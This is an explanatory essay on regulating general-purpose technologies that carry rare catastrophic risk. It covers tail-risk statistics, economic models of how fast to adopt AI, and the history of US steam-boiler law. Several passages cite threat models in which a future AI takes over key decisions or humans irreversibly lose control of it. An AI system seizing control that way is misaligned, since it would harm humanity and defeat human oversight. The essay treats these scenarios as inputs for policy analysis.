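# Governing general-purpose technologies that carry a risk of catastrophe

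## Why widespread use and rare catastrophe call for different rules

A general-purpose technology spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples. Governments mostly regulate such technologies piecemeal and with hindsight. Courts award damages after accidents, transport ministries write rules for trains while health ministries write others for hospital equipment, and standards tighten as experience builds up. Governments regulate a few dangerous industries very differently. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor needs official approval before it starts, and must then admit inspectors and account for its fuel.

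Technologies are hard to regulate when people use them nearly everywhere, almost always harmlessly, but they could on rare occasions cause a disaster. Industrial chemistry, genetic engineering and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI) have all raised this problem. Neither the usual rules for widespread use nor those for rare catastrophe fit such technologies well, because of how the technologies spread and what people can learn from a long period without accidents.

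### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave "general-purpose technology" its standard definition, based on three properties, in a 1995 article. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, restate the properties as pervasiveness (the technology spreads to most sectors), improvement (it gets better over time and so keeps lowering its users' costs) and "innovation spawning" (it makes new products and processes easier to invent). They also concede that most technologies have each property to some degree, so general-purpose technologies differ from others only in how much of each they have. The boundary is therefore loose, and David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, looked at a list that ran from the waterwheel to the laser and worried that the concept "may be getting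 out of hand".

Electricity is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, and it spread slowly. The world's first large central power station opened at Pearl Street in New York in 1882. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of the electric era to 1894, when electricity supplied about one percent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry. They date its end to around 1929, when adoption levelled off, about 47 years after Pearl Street opened.

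Much of the delay came from factories that still worked. Their owners had built them around water or steam, with one engine turning long shafts and belts, and as David and Wright explain, tearing out a serviceable plant did not pay. Many owners just added electric motors to what they had, each motor turning a section of shafting that drove a group of machines. The large gains came later, when owners put a separate motor on each machine. They could then do without the heavy shafts, build lighter single-storey factories, set out the machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the others. Electricity's share of the power used in American factories went from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Over the same decade, manufacturing output relative to inputs of labour and capital grew by more than five percent a year, after some three decades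 of growth below one percent. (David and Wright do not credit electricity alone. Wages rose sharply once mass immigration from Europe ended, and employers reorganised work for that reason too.)

For a regulator, two things follow from this history. Most of the benefit came from people outside the electrical industry, who redesigned their own factories in ways that nobody at Pearl Street could have listed in advance, so a government that had tried to approve electricity use by use would have had to approve things no one had yet thought of. And the slow pace left courts, insurers and inspectors decades in which to learn from mishaps while much of the economy still ran on something else. A technology that spreads faster leaves less time for this. (How fast a society should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous is a question for which economists now have formal models.)

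### Tail risk, and what a quiet record can prove

A tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss, named for the far end, or tail, of the range of possible outcomes. Comparing two hypothetical technologies shows why such a risk is awkward to deal with.

Technology A causes 100 deaths every year. Technology B causes none in a normal year, but each year it carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills 10 million people. B's expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year (10 million ÷ 10,000), ten times that of A. Yet over 50 years, B has about a 99.5 percent chance of causing no deaths, (1 − 1/10,000)^50, while A kills 5,000 people.

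Suppose a government introduces a safety measure that halves the danger of both A and B. A's deaths fall from 100 a year to 50, and anyone who reads the statistics will notice within a year or two. B's chance of going 50 years without a catastrophe rises from 99.5 to 99.75 percent, a change nobody can observe. A design change that mistakenly doubled B's danger would be just as hard to notice, because the chance of 50 years without a catastrophe would still be 99 percent.

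Medical statisticians use the "rule of three", which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published in 1983, to estimate how high a risk could be despite a clean record. If an event has a probability *p* on each occasion, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent occasions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05, to allow a five percent chance of error, gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) as the largest *p* compatible with a clean record, which is very close to 3/*n* once *n* is above 30 or so. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons who were reporting zero deaths from new keyhole operations to use the rule. It applied the rule to published series of operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major injury to a blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true rates could still have been as high as 4 in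 1,000 or even 12 in 100.

For technology B, *n* is 50 years, so the rule gives an upper bound of 3/50, or 6 percent (the exact formula gives 5.8). Fifty years without an accident therefore rule out only yearly rates above about 6 percent, and a 6 percent rate would mean ten million deaths every 17 years on average. B's actual rate, 1 in 10,000, is 600 times lower. Lowering the bound to that rate by waiting would take about 30,000 years without an accident.

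The bound is tighter when many separate installations run side by side. A hundred plants operating for 50 years provide 5,000 plant-years of experience, which lowers the bound to 0.06 percent a year for each plant, provided the plants fail independently of one another. The bound is less reliable when the technology keeps changing, because the rule assumes the same *p* throughout. A general-purpose technology by definition keeps improving, so the version in use in year 50 may have a record of only a year or two.

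The 6 percent is also an upper bound and a poor estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against using such bounds as cautious estimates, because the caution can backfire when the number is used in a later decision. It would here, because six percent of ten million is 600,000 expected deaths a year, and by that reasoning a government would have to ban any new technology for which someone could imagine a large enough disaster. The paper recommends using all available information and making its uncertainty explicit. For B, this would mean failure rates of individual parts, near misses, laboratory tests and physical models. Unlike accident statistics, such evidence does not accumulate on its own. Someone has to collect it before the disaster, and the firms that hold it may have little reason to share it.

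People also misjudge risk when the record contains no major disasters. An essay on *cognitive biases* in the judgement of risk notes that people who have lived through minor floods treat them as the upper limit of what a flood can do, and that where engineers have stopped the minor floods, people build on the flood plain. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a legal analysis of rare catastrophic risks, gives related reasons why such risks are neglected: people struggle to picture an event outside anyone's memory, their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, and the law deters such events too weakly. Wiener thinks society's inability to learn from experience is a better argument for precaution than the usual one, uncertainty, because the first catastrophe may already be an unacceptable loss. He also warns that precaution needs careful analysis, because a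 measure against one catastrophe can raise the chance of another.

### What a rule can attach to, and when it can act

A safety rule applies to one of four things: a use of the technology, a product, a firm, or an input that the technology needs. It can take effect before anyone is harmed or afterwards. Road transport has examples of every combination.

| The rule attaches to | Before harm | After harm |
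|---|---|---|
| A use | Driving tests and speed limits | Prosecution of a driver who has injured someone |
| A product | Crash tests that a car model must pass before sale | Recall of a model whose brakes have failed |
| A firm | A licence to run a bus company | Loss of the licence, or damages to injured passengers |
| An input | A ban on lead in petrol | A claim against the refinery that sold contaminated fuel |

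A rule's target determines whom it affects. A speed limit on mountain roads affects only the people who drive there, but it helps only if the authorities already know that those roads are dangerous and can monitor them. A rule on petrol affects every petrol vehicle on every road, so it covers uses that no official has thought of, as well as harmless ones. Rules on inputs are powerful when the input is a chokepoint, meaning an input, place or firm that every dangerous use must pass through and that a regulator can monitor.

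Licensing requires official approval before an activity begins or a product goes on sale, so it burdens careful and careless applicants alike, and officials have to foresee what might go wrong. Liability applies only after harm has occurred, and only to those who caused it, so the judge knows what happened. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay whether or not it was careless, so the court does not even have to work out what reasonable care would have been. But liability protects the public in advance only through the threat of having to pay, and that threat is weak when the damage would far exceed everything the firm owns, as it would for any company if ten million people died.

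### Two approaches and the dilemma between them

For widespread technologies, countries mostly combine rules on uses and products with liability for harm after it occurs. Each sector has its own regulator that knows the dangers there, product standards are written in response to accidents, and insurers charge more for what has gone wrong before. This system costs little compared with the activity it covers, and nobody has to predict how a technology will develop. But it works only if accidents are frequent enough to count and small enough that society can absorb each one and correct the fault before the next. Investigators must also be able to trace the harm to somebody who can pay for it. Technology A meets all of these conditions, but Technology B's accidents would be too rare and too large, and whoever was responsible probably could not pay.

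The alternative is the contained-industry model, which confines a dangerous technology to a few operators, usually by controlling a scarce input. The state forbids anyone to hold or handle the input without a licence and issues few licences. It inspects the sites and stocks, and treats any missing quantity as an emergency even if nobody has been harmed. These controls apply before any disaster, so regulators do not need to learn from past ones.

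Restricting a technology to a few operators requires a lasting chokepoint, with no cheaper route around it. Operators must be few enough to inspect, and foreign governments must apply similar controls, or the activity will move abroad. A handful of operators must also be able to deliver most of the benefit. Nuclear reactors meet this condition because millions of people can use the electricity without touching the fuel. Electric motors would not have met it, since their benefits came from thousands of factory owners trying out new layouts. A rule that confined motors to a few approved sites would have prevented most of that experimentation along with the danger.

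A government faces a trade-off when a general-purpose technology carries a small risk of catastrophe. It can regulate specific uses and leave the harmless majority alone, but it may then miss the catastrophic use, which may fall outside every sector regulator's remit or involve someone who does not intend to apply for a permit. Regulating the technology itself gives the government a better chance of catching the dangerous use but burdens every harmless one.

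Suppose that 100 million people use technology B, that its risk of catastrophe amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year, and that the government requires each user to hold a permit costing $100 a year in fees and trouble. The permits would cost $10 billion a year, or $10 million per expected life saved if they removed the risk completely. If they removed only a tenth of it, which seems more likely for a paper permit, they would cost $100 million per expected life saved. Now suppose that the catastrophe requires an ingredient that only 100 firms can make. Inspecting each firm at $10 million a year would cost $1 billion, and if this also removed a tenth of the risk, it would cost $10 million per expected life saved. The tenfold saving comes entirely from having a point at which the government can regulate the dangerous uses separately from the harmless ones.

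These estimates are only as reliable as the probability they start from. If the true chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, every cost per life saved is ten times higher, and 50 years without a disaster would not show which rate is right. People who agree on all the facts about a technology can therefore still disagree by a factor of ten or more about what a precaution is worth. Some critics of containment conclude that the money should go into resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source, because it helps even when the forecast was wrong.

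### Why AI is said to belong to both classes

The case for calling AI a general-purpose technology is now fairly conventional among economists. *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (Calvino, Haerle and Liu, 2025), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), finds that generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, appears to show all three properties of such a technology. The textbook treatment in *AI and the Economy* (2026) makes the same claim without the hedge.

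*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) finds "suggestive evidence" that generative AI has the properties of a general-purpose technology. Estimates of its pervasiveness vary widely. A US Census Bureau survey put the share of American firms using AI at roughly 17 percent in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88 percent a few months earlier. Most of the gap probably arises because the Census sample represents all firms, nearly all of which are small, while McKinsey's leans heavily towards large corporations. Half of workers had used AI on the job by late 2025, but only 13 percent did so daily. The evidence of improvement is firmer. The price of a given amount of computation on graphics chips fell by about 24 percent a year between 2007 and 2024, and through 2024 the cost of training a model of a given size halved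 roughly every eight months. As examples of inventions in other sectors, the paper cites programming assistants, robots that use AI models to navigate, and software agents that handle medical paperwork.

The claim that AI also carries a tail risk rests more on argument than on any record, as we would expect from the arithmetic of technology B. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) class today's AI models with the steam engine and electricity. They also argue that a future system able to do every economically valuable task better than people could take over the important decisions and, if its goals conflicted with human flourishing, cause human extinction. They see "no room for trial and error", because people could not correct a system that had already taken control. This is the most extreme form of Wiener's point about learning. The argument concerns systems more powerful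 than a programming assistant, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that other writers, many of them economists, consider both the fear of extinction and the hope of explosive growth greatly exaggerated.

People could cause a catastrophe by misusing AI, even if the AI has no goals of its own. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) likens AI to nuclear technology partly because AI is dual-use, meaning that the same capability has beneficial and harmful uses. For example, a model that helps to design drugs might also help someone to design a new pathogen. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large group of independent experts, contains a similar view. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the experts consider usefulness and risk closely linked, so that large gains in performance also increase the potential dangers.

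Makrehchi proposes governing most uses with ordinary tools, such as standards, audits and liability, and keeping a "tail-risk playbook" for the extreme ones, with capability thresholds, independent audits, staged release and means of shutting a system down. This division is sensible if someone can tell in advance which uses are extreme. Dual use makes that difficult, since a chemist and a poisoner may ask the same model much the same questions. The other way to identify extreme uses would be by their need for a scarce input, but Makrehchi sees a difference between AI and nuclear technology here. Fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas an AI model is a file of numbers that anyone can copy at almost no cost once its developer has released it.

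## How fast to adopt a technology that might cause disaster

Besides permitting or restricting a technology, a government can try to control how quickly it spreads. Slower adoption means people go without something better for longer, but if the technology proves disastrous, less of the economy depends on it when people find out. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built an economic model of this trade-off with generative AI in mind, and most later work either extends or criticizes the model.

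### A threshold for each sector

The model economy has many sectors, each using an old technology or a new one. The new one improves faster, but it may turn out to have seriously harmful uses (a "disaster"). Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will happen. If it does, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to give up language models even if these prove to harm learning. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one.

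A planner who wants the most output, net of damage and discounted over time, should let a sector adopt if its potential damage is below a threshold *L*. Equation 7 of the paper gives the threshold:

(L − α) / (ρ − gN) = (α − e^(−q)) / (μλη) − e^(−q) / (ρ − gO)

- α measures how well the new technology suits the sector. With α = 1, the sector's output equals the technology's quality.
- e^(−q) is the old technology's quality divided by the new one's, so 0.667 means that the old technology produces two-thirds as much.
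- ρ is the discount rate, and gN and gO are the yearly growth rates of the new and old technologies.
- μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming at all.
- λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming. A λ of 0.05 means a wait of 20 years on average.
- η is the chance that a sector using the new technology cannot switch back.

The product μλη is therefore the yearly chance that disaster strikes and a given sector cannot switch back to the old technology. The threshold *L* is in the same units as a sector's yearly damage. With α = 1, a damage of 2 means yearly harm worth twice the sector's output. The equation assumes that damage is at least as large as output, so any sector able to switch back would.

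With α = 1, e^(−q) = 0.667, ρ = 0.05, gN = 0.03, gO = 0.01 and μλη = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.333/0.01 − 0.667/0.04, or about 16.7. Multiplying by ρ − gN, which is 0.02, and adding α gives a threshold of 1.33. The last column below assumes that damages are spread evenly across sectors, from one to five times output, the range Acemoglu and Lensman use in their example.

| Case | Threshold | Sectors that should adopt |
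|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1.33 | 8 percent |
| New technology grows at 4 percent instead of 3 | 1.17 | 4 percent |
| Belief in disaster halves | 2.00 | 25 percent |

In the model, each year without a disaster multiplies the odds of disaster by e^(−λ), a drop of about 5 percent when λ is 0.05. A planner who initially puts the probability of disaster at 40 percent needs about 20 such years to halve it to 20 percent.

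### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

The second row of the table is surprising, because one would expect a technology that improves faster to be more attractive. A sector right at the starting threshold, with damage of 1.33, illustrates what happens. Adopting this year gains it 0.333 in output. If disaster strikes and the sector is stuck, it loses the old technology's output, worth 0.667/0.04 = 16.7 in present value. It also suffers damage beyond what it produces, with a present value of 0.333/0.02 = 16.7. The total loss is 33.3, and a 1 percent yearly chance of losing that much exactly cancels the gain.

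Now suppose the new technology grows at 4 percent. Damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so the excess damage is worth 0.333/0.01 = 33.3 and the total loss rises to 50. The expected loss is now 0.5 a year. The gain from adopting this year is still 0.333, because the technology improves whether or not this sector uses it, and a sector that waits a year can still adopt the better version.

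That last assumption is important because the model underestimates the losses from waiting when adopters do much to improve the technology, as factory owners did with electric motors.

Faster growth also widens the gap between the two technologies over time, which at first favors earlier adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman work through an example in which the initial estimated probability of disaster is 20 percent, the discount rate is 4 percent and half of sectors cannot switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent. With the same values, the equation implies that adoption should start after about 18 years at the slower growth rate and after about 9 at the faster one.

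The paradox also depends on damages being large. In the journal version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) added sectors whose damage would be smaller than their output. These sectors would keep using the new technology in the long run even after a disaster, and for them faster growth means faster adoption.

### Why one rule for every sector falls short

Firms left to themselves adopt the technology too early because they count only the damage they would bear themselves. A tax on its use is one remedy, but it often cannot work if everyone pays the same rate.

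Suppose that scheduling software in hospitals could do damage of 1.2, all of it borne by the hospitals, while the same technology on social media could do damage of 4, of which the platforms would bear only 1.1. If adoption is worthwhile only when damage is below 1.33, hospitals should adopt and platforms should wait. Without a tax, both adopt, because each would bear less than 1.33 itself. A uniform tax deters the hospitals first, since they expect the larger private loss, so any rate high enough to stop the platforms also stops the hospitals. Such a tax can produce the right result only if the sectors that would do the most harm to society would also bear the largest losses themselves.

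In theory, a separate tax for each sector solves the problem. Each sector pays for the expected damage that its firms ignore, which is μλη × (social damage − private damage)/(ρ − gN) per unit of the technology's quality. Hospitals would pay nothing, and platforms would pay 1.45 times their output, which amounts to a ban. Under a cruder alternative, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, the government lets sectors below a chosen level of harm adopt the technology freely and bars the rest until a set date. There is always some sandbox that does better than leaving firms alone, and combining a sandbox with a uniform tax does better than using either one alone.

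### Whether waiting teaches anything

In this model, people learn about the risk as time passes, so a year without disaster is equally reassuring whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers the opposite case, in which people discover harm only through use.

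Gans's model has two periods. Suppose full adoption is worth 1 per period, a harmful technology does damage of 3, and the planner believes harm is 40 percent likely. Adopting now has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so a planner who ignored the future would refuse. But full adoption reveals whether the technology is harmful. With probability 0.6 it is harmless and yields another 1 next period, and with probability 0.4 the planner withdraws it. If next period counts for 0.9 of this one, adoption is worth −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.34, so the planner should adopt the technology to find out. If nobody can withdraw it, the second period brings another expected loss and full adoption is worth −0.38. Irreversibility is therefore a reason for more caution, and for a range of beliefs Gans finds it best to adopt partially and watch.

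The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans considers misinformation, job losses and threats to cybersecurity, which would become apparent fairly soon with millions of users. Neither kind of learning helps much with a rare catastrophe. If λ in Acemoglu and Lensman's belief rule is 1 in 10,000 a year, the rate for technology B in the previous section, a belief of 20 percent falls only to 19.9 percent after 50 years without a disaster. With the other starting values and η at one half, the threshold is then about 667, so only sectors whose yearly damage could exceed 667 times their output should hold back, and they would learn almost nothing by doing so. In this model, the case for gradual adoption depends on disasters that would happen within a few decades if they were going to happen at all. For rarer disasters, the decision depends on how bad they would be.

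### When the possible loss is everyone

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner is also neutral towards risk, so a certain loss of 1 counts the same as a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100. That is hard to defend when the loss could be human extinction. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) treats extinction directly and shows how much the adoption decision depends on people's attitude to risk.

In Jones's simplest model, each year of running advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the expected loss in the first year is 1 percent of six times consumption, or 6 percent of consumption. This is less than the 10 percent gain, so running the AI that year is worthwhile. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more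 relative to their consumption. At the same 1 percent risk, they should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

How soon people should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. In that case people should carry on for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have accepted a one in three chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, another common choice, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57 percent richer and have accepted a 4 percent chance. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should never start in either case, because 2 percent of 6 is more than the gain. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

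In a second version, people face a single risk of extinction in exchange for permanent growth of 10 percent a year. They should accept at most a 4.9 percent chance of extinction if the coefficient is 2, and 1.9 percent if it is 3. Even infinite consumption raises these limits only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limits for 10 percent growth rise to 29 and 26.5 percent, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

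These limits assume that a 10 percent chance of everyone dying is as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would justify lower limits. He also notes that poor people should be more willing than rich people to accept the risk. So two governments with the same estimate of the danger could reasonably want to adopt the technology at very different speeds.

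### Speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. Learning by doing comes from scaling a technology up, which may be impossible to reverse if the technology proves dangerous. Learning by waiting comes with time at a given scale, but it delays the benefits. In the model, a firm chooses how far to scale up at each date and can never scale back down. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. The regulator does not know the firm's exact preferences or how much the firm is learning privately.

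Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology given what it knows, and caps the firm at that level. The firm pays nothing below the cap. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in, much as the rules on recombinant DNA research loosened after scientists learned more about its risks.

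In the worst case, the firm knows no more than the regulator, and no policy can do better than the path the regulator would choose itself. A firm that knows more may stay below the cap. The regulator loses nothing by allowing this, because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, so anything that makes the firm hold back would also justify society holding back.

Among policies with this guarantee, an adaptive speed limit is also the only one that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. If the regulator also taxed scaling up below the cap, for example, the firm might stop too early, and the regulator would then want to drop the tax.

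Koh and Sanguanmoo do not advocate a limit on AI today. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a lot. Their argument is fair for harms that appear through use, but not for rare catastrophes.

### The pacing models of 2026

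In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the most capable AI systems so that safety research can catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), other heads of American AI firms soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The paper models two firms that each choose a speed between a pause and a full race, with a risk of disaster whenever the leading system gets ahead of safety. Cooperation is difficult because each firm expects the other to press on, but it becomes easier if firms take into account even some of the losses a disaster would impose on society.

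Whether delay reduces risk depends on where the risk comes from. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) separates the risk of having a model of a given capability in use, which builds up every month, from the risk of training a stronger model, which builds up with each gain in capability. Going slower doesn't by itself reduce the risk of each gain, and it adds months of risk from the models in use. Delay therefore helps only if the added time produces something that lowers these risks, usually safety research.

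In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks how productive that research would need to be. His numerical scenario uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control. A regulator wants to cap the risk at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, and can delay development by a year before a foreign rival catches up.

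In this scenario, operating the final model without any safety research would create about 57 times the danger allowed by the cap for all three companies. To meet the cap, a lab must halve the danger 5.8 times. If it devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline.

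Gan also describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed level. The lab does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including all the value from the first two years. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the assumed level, another version of the policy reduces that loss to 4.1 percent, also with an 8 percent risk of catastrophe.

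Delay can increase the risk of catastrophe if nothing is learned in the meantime. One proposal sets minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, leaving 7.7 percent for capability research in this scenario. If the safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer with each dangerous model. Even in that case, a one-year pause at the very start would lower the chance by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the lab later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. The same pause would raise the risk if it started after about month 13.

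Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that moving compute from customers to safety research, most of it early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. If the chance starts at 25 percent, the same approach cuts it to 14 percent. Labs should also take compute from capability research if customers could use less than 63.5 percent of all compute once development is finished.

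All of these figures follow from the forecasters' judgments. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, far below 75 percent. A lower starting risk does not change the 0.57 or the 0.69 if the cap falls in proportion. But both numbers are fractions of a productivity that Gan inferred from another judgment, that a regime of government risk caps would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. He treats that regime as a year's pause.

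### What a regulator would have to observe

| Rule | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|
| Sector taxes or a sandbox (Acemoglu and Lensman) | The harm possible in each sector; for taxes, also the firms' own share of it and the chance of being unable to switch back |
| Adaptive speed limit (Koh and Sanguanmoo) | How far each firm has scaled up, and new evidence of danger |
| Minimum compute for safety research (Gan) | What each lab does with its compute |
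| Pause on capability research (Gan) | That the research has stopped, and that the freed compute really goes to safety |
| Cap on monthly risk (Gan) | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

Compute is the easiest of these to watch. Large data centres are hard to hide, and cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Distinguishing safety research from capability research is much harder, as Gan points out, partly because good safety research can also make models more capable.

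The cap on monthly risk is the most direct rule and the hardest to check. Suppose the cap is 1 percent a month and a lab runs at 2 percent. It has about a 79 percent chance of getting through the year without a catastrophe, compared with 89 percent for a lab that complies, so assessors could learn little from a year without one. They would have to judge the risk from tests and the lab's own records. Officials using the SAFE AI Act's power to limit the pace of development in the United States would face the same difficulty, and they would also need to know how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has yet measured.

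## Steam boilers and electricity, where the dangerous part was regulated

Steam engines drove boats, sawmills, shoe factories and locomotives, and in all of them the boiler was the part most likely to kill people. Inspecting a boiler is far easier than checking an AI lab's monthly risk of catastrophe. Even so, 99 years passed between the first major steamboat explosion, in 1816, and the publication of a boiler code for the whole United States, in 1915.

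### The steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852

Congress began with steamboats, because one explosion on a crowded boat could kill a hundred people. In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151, and by July Congress had passed the first federal safety law. It required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. *Administration and “The Democracy”* (Mashaw, 2008), a legal history of the period, describes how little the law said about what an inspection was. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, who needed no particular knowledge of boilers and only had to find a boiler "fit for use". The owner paid the inspector $5 for each boiler certificate. Since a boat passed through many districts, its captain could choose the most lenient inspector.

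The law relied mainly on punishment after the event. It treated any explosion as evidence of negligence, and officers whose carelessness killed people faced manslaughter charges. In ten years, prosecutors brought 18 cases and won nine convictions, and six of the people convicted escaped some or all of the penalty. Congress also got some of the engineering wrong. It ordered crews to open the safety valves whenever a boat stopped, which may have set off explosions under some conditions.

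Congress had better advice available. Between 1831 and 1836 the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, studied explosions with federal money and blew up test boilers in a quarry. The experimenters disproved the common belief that water inside a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also showed that a boiler could burst violently without a sudden rise in pressure. They drafted a bill with pressure tests and minimum plate thicknesses, but Congress left out nearly all of its provisions in 1838.

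The law of 1852 was much stronger. Nine supervising inspectors ran the system, and local inspectors received fixed salaries, so they no longer competed for owners' fees. A boiler's working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch, and inspectors tested each boiler by filling it with water and pumping it up to one and a half times its working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a boiler that fails this test tends to leak or crack instead of exploding. Makers had to stamp their iron plates with the grade of the metal, and each boat needed a second safety valve in a locked case, where the crew could not tamper with it. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots, and the supervising board could write new rules as it learned.

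### How much the 1852 law achieved

The government compared 1,571 deaths in the five years before the law with 315 on the western rivers in the five years after. As Mashaw points out, the first number was probably too high because it came from newspapers. In the late 1850s, newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. But even if the true earlier figure was half of 1,571, deaths fell by 60 percent while traffic grew.

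Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, rebuilt the record from shipping directories and calculated yearly rates relative to the distance passengers and crew travelled. The table averages these rates for the western rivers.

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1833–37 | 23 | 221 |
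| 1839–43 | 10 | 83 |
| 1848–52 | 8 | 105 |
| 1853–57 | 2.4 | 19 |
| 1858–60 | 2.2 | 42 |

Steamboat boilers were getting safer before Congress passed its first law in 1838. Explosions fell further after that, but Langlois and colleagues found that the law had no significant effect once they allowed for the existing trend, the age of the boats and crowding on board. They found a significant effect for the 1852 law. They estimate that if the earlier trend had continued, the rate of explosions per person-mile in 1853 would have been more than four times the actual rate. By 1860 it would have been only about 1.7 times the actual rate, so the law seems to have brought forward an improvement that was coming anyway.

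Some of that improvement came from better equipment. On early boats, the pump that fed the boiler ran off the main shaft and stopped whenever the boat did. At the dock, the water level fell while the fire still burned, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. Shortly before 1852, many owners installed a separate pump that kept working when the boat stopped. In 1849 the government also printed 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the Franklin Institute's findings. Langlois and colleagues suspect that this research did more for safety than the regulations. But the timing favours the law, because the effect disappeared when they moved the supposed break to 1848 or 1850 and weakened when they moved it to 1854 or 1856.

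The law did not prevent the worst disaster. On April 27, 1865, three of the four boilers on the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,200 people on board. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reports more than 1,500 deaths, while Carrier Management (2023), an insurance magazine, reports more than 1,800. Even the lower figure is nearly five times the 315 deaths in the law's first five years. Investigators never settled the cause. Design World suggests that the water in the boilers was too low and that the overloaded boat's swaying threw it against hot metal. If so, the boilers could have passed a pressure test and still failed on that voyage.

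### Insurers who inspected

Most boilers were on land, where the federal law did not apply. *Scientific American* complained in 1869, in *Boiler Explosions*, that there were hundreds of boilers on land for every one on water and that states barely supervised them. Carrier Management puts the rate in the 1860s at one explosion every four days. According to HSB, the successor of the company that took up the problem, many factory owners expected to lose a boiler and a worker or two from time to time.

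That company was the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which local businessmen founded in 1866. It sold inspection and insurance together, as British firms had begun to do a few years earlier. An inspector under the 1838 law earned the same $5 whether or not the boiler later blew up, whereas Hartford had to pay for every explosion its inspectors failed to prevent. (Insurers who could not control the risk had a worse time of it. By 1842 steamboat underwriters had stopped covering boiler explosions altogether.)

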